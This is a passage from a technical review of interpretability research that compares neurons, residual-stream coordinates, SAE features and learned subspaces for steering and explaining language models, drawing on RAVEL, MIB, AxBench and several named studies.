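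The repetition matters because the first estimates are unreliable. In Llama 3.2 3B, some of the 16 coordinates with the highest predicted effects on translation lowered the right word's logit. The logit also did not rise steadily with intervention strength. When Ernst and colleagues varied two coordinates in different layers together, the best strength differed between the two.

The paper compares the method with function vectors, which are made by averaging the outputs of influential attention heads and are then added to the residual stream. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks in which the answer does not appear in the prompt, such as naming a country's capital.

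| Intervention | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Function vector in the best layer for each task | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| 64 coordinates, one shared strength, no repetition | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 64 coordinates, full method | 0.89 | 0.87 |

On many tasks, changing between 4 and 32 coordinates was enough to steer the model. This is an impressive steering result, but it doesn't clearly show that single coordinates work better than directions. Within one layer of Llama or Qwen, the method adds the same list of numbers to the heads' outputs on every prompt. The next matrix turns this list into a fixed vector in the residual stream, so the intervention is itself a step along a direction. The nonlinear effects that Ernst and colleagues found show that averaging is a poor way to choose a direction, but not that a better-chosen direction would fail.

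Unlike function vectors, the full method also trained on the right answers for each task. Ernst and colleagues ran a more evenly matched comparison on AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether steering can work a given concept into a model's replies without making them irrelevant or clumsy. Their method performed about as well as recent dense methods, including trained ones, when it could change as many coordinates as the residual stream has, which is 2,304 in the smaller Gemma model and 3,584 in the larger.

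The chosen coordinates were not specific to one concept, either. Ernst and colleagues examined 150 concepts they had successfully steered in the larger model with 256 coordinates each, and found that 81 coordinates were used in more than 80% of the interventions. The remaining coordinates did carry some information about meaning, since related concepts tended to share more coordinates.

### Redundant units in a feed-forward layer

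Oskin (2026) found in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* that losing a single unit can do much less harm than we might expect if a few dozen coordinates can switch on a task. He trained a 125-million-parameter language model in which some MLP neurons calculate A·B or A·(1 − B), where A and B are numbers between 0 and 1 that the neuron reads from the residual stream. The first product is high when two features are present, and the second when one is present and the other absent.

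Oskin could recognise the meanings of a small subset of these units without training an SAE. He found that the model used the features these units tracked, but that each unit was redundant because others could serve the same function. Each unit's logic was explicit, but A and B were usually distributed patterns with several meanings.

Despite this redundancy, a few units can be enough to steer the model if the researcher chooses their strength, even when no single unit is necessary. Suppose 50 units each add 0.2 to the right answer's lead when a task is active, for a total of 10. Removing one lowers the lead to 9.8, which doesn't change the answer. Now suppose the task is inactive and the wrong answer leads by 3. Driving four of the units at four times their usual strength adds 4 × 4 × 0.2 = 3.2 to the right answer, which is enough to flip the result.

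Oskin's result comes from one small model with an unusual design, so it is weak evidence about how redundant neurons are in Llama or Qwen.

### Why the rankings differ

The studies differ in so many ways that their rankings barely contradict one another.

| Study | What it calls a neuron | What the researcher specifies first | Does fitting use the desired answers? | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Coordinate of the residual stream | An attribute | Yes for DBM and DAS | Change one attribute and keep the others |
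| MIB | Coordinate of any hidden vector | A variable in a causal model | Yes for masks and DAS | Match the causal model's answers after a swap |
| Arora and colleagues | MLP activation | A behaviour | No fitting, but the scores use the right answer's gradient | Reproduce the behaviour with few units |
| Ernst and colleagues | Coordinate of an attention head's output | A task or concept | Yes | Produce the behaviour |
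| Oskin | Unit inside a modified MLP | Nothing | No | Read what the units compute |

What counts as a "neuron" in RAVEL and MIB limits what they can establish. Huang and colleagues present their results as a reason to go beyond neurons, but they tested coordinates of the residual stream, where there was little reason to expect interpretable units. The same is true of the coordinates of an attention head's output, because no nonlinearity acts on them separately. The success of DAS is therefore not evidence against MLP neurons, nor is the success of sparse steering evidence for them.

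Neither benchmark's published comparison includes MLP activations. The residual stream at layer 16 contains the output of every earlier block, while the neurons in one MLP control only that block's contribution, so swapping one layer's neurons would leave the original country represented in the other blocks' outputs. A fair test would let the mask choose neurons from many layers and give DAS access to the same layers.

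DAS also has the advantage of being trained to find a specified variable. In RAVEL, scores generally rise with supervision, from methods that learn features without labels, to a probe trained on labels, to methods trained on swaps. MIB therefore treats DAS as an upper reference point for methods that learn features without supervision. An SAE or a list of neurons can suggest a variable that no one had thought of, but a benchmark of named variables doesn't measure this. A low score can also result from either a bad method or a bad hypothesis, so the poor results on the carry remain ambiguous, as they did with Boundless DAS.

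It also matters whether an intervention isolates a variable or only produces a behaviour. When Huang and colleagues swapped more dimensions, Cause generally went up and Iso went down. The 12 steering tasks measure something like Cause but have no counterpart to Iso. On those tasks, a set of 64 coordinates that made the model translate everything into French would lose no points for translating text it should have left alone. AxBench is stricter because it also scores whether the reply follows the instruction and is fluent, and the sparse method no longer had a clear lead there.

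### Choosing a unit by purpose

In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller and colleagues argue that the best unit depends on the researcher's purpose. Whatever the purpose, they want a unit that uses little of the network, covers varied inputs, affects only the behaviour in question and stays faithful to the original model. Explaining a behaviour also requires a unit that people can understand. Testing a hypothesis doesn't, because the hypothesis supplies the meaning. Researchers doing this should mainly look at IIA. For editing or steering, success at the task matters most, and if two interventions succeed equally, the smaller and more general one is better.

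RAVEL and MIB both test hypotheses about a named variable by swapping parts of the hidden representation between inputs, and learned subspaces generally score highest. But even for this purpose, the ranking depends on the variable and the layer. When the variable is the letter of the correct colour, every type of unit reaches at least 99% in some layer of Llama. When it is the carry in Gemma, the subspaces learned by DAS do slightly worse than coordinates.

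In steering, the preference for using little of the network is ambiguous unless we specify whether to count dimensions or changed coordinates. Steering along a single direction in the residual stream uses one dimension but changes thousands of coordinates, whereas steering just 64 coordinates spread over many layers uses 64 dimensions.

The case against neurons is weakest when the goal is explanation. Mueller and colleagues say that features from a well-trained SAE are typically easier to interpret than neurons, though they doubt that anyone can yet measure this reliably. Neither benchmark tried to measure ease of interpretation. Since then, Arora and colleagues have found circuits of MLP neurons about as small as circuits of SAE features, and Tigges and colleagues have reported good descriptions for many neurons. So a researcher who accepts that explanation needs understandable units could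 still choose neurons.

MIB's other track, which scores circuits, offers the most direct evidence that purpose affects rankings. One score rewards circuits that perform the task well, even if they outdo the full model, which can happen when a circuit leaves out components that favour the wrong answer. The other penalises any difference from the full model. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner among the competition's entries because the best method depended on the score. On the choice between two names in Qwen 2.5, for example, one entry performed better (1.88 against 1.71), while the other was closer to the full model (a distance of 0.01 against 0.02). The margins are small, and the rankings compare methods of finding circuits, not neurons with subspaces.

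The view that the best kind of unit depends on the purpose is hard to refute if each purpose has its own benchmark, because any reversal in the rankings then counts as support. A better test would compare MLP neurons, SAE features and DAS subspaces for the same variable in the same model, such as a city's country in Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers could measure how well each isolates the country, how well each steers the model, and how well each helps people predict the model's answers to new questions. If one kind of unit did best on all three measures, the purpose would matter much less than Mueller and colleagues think.
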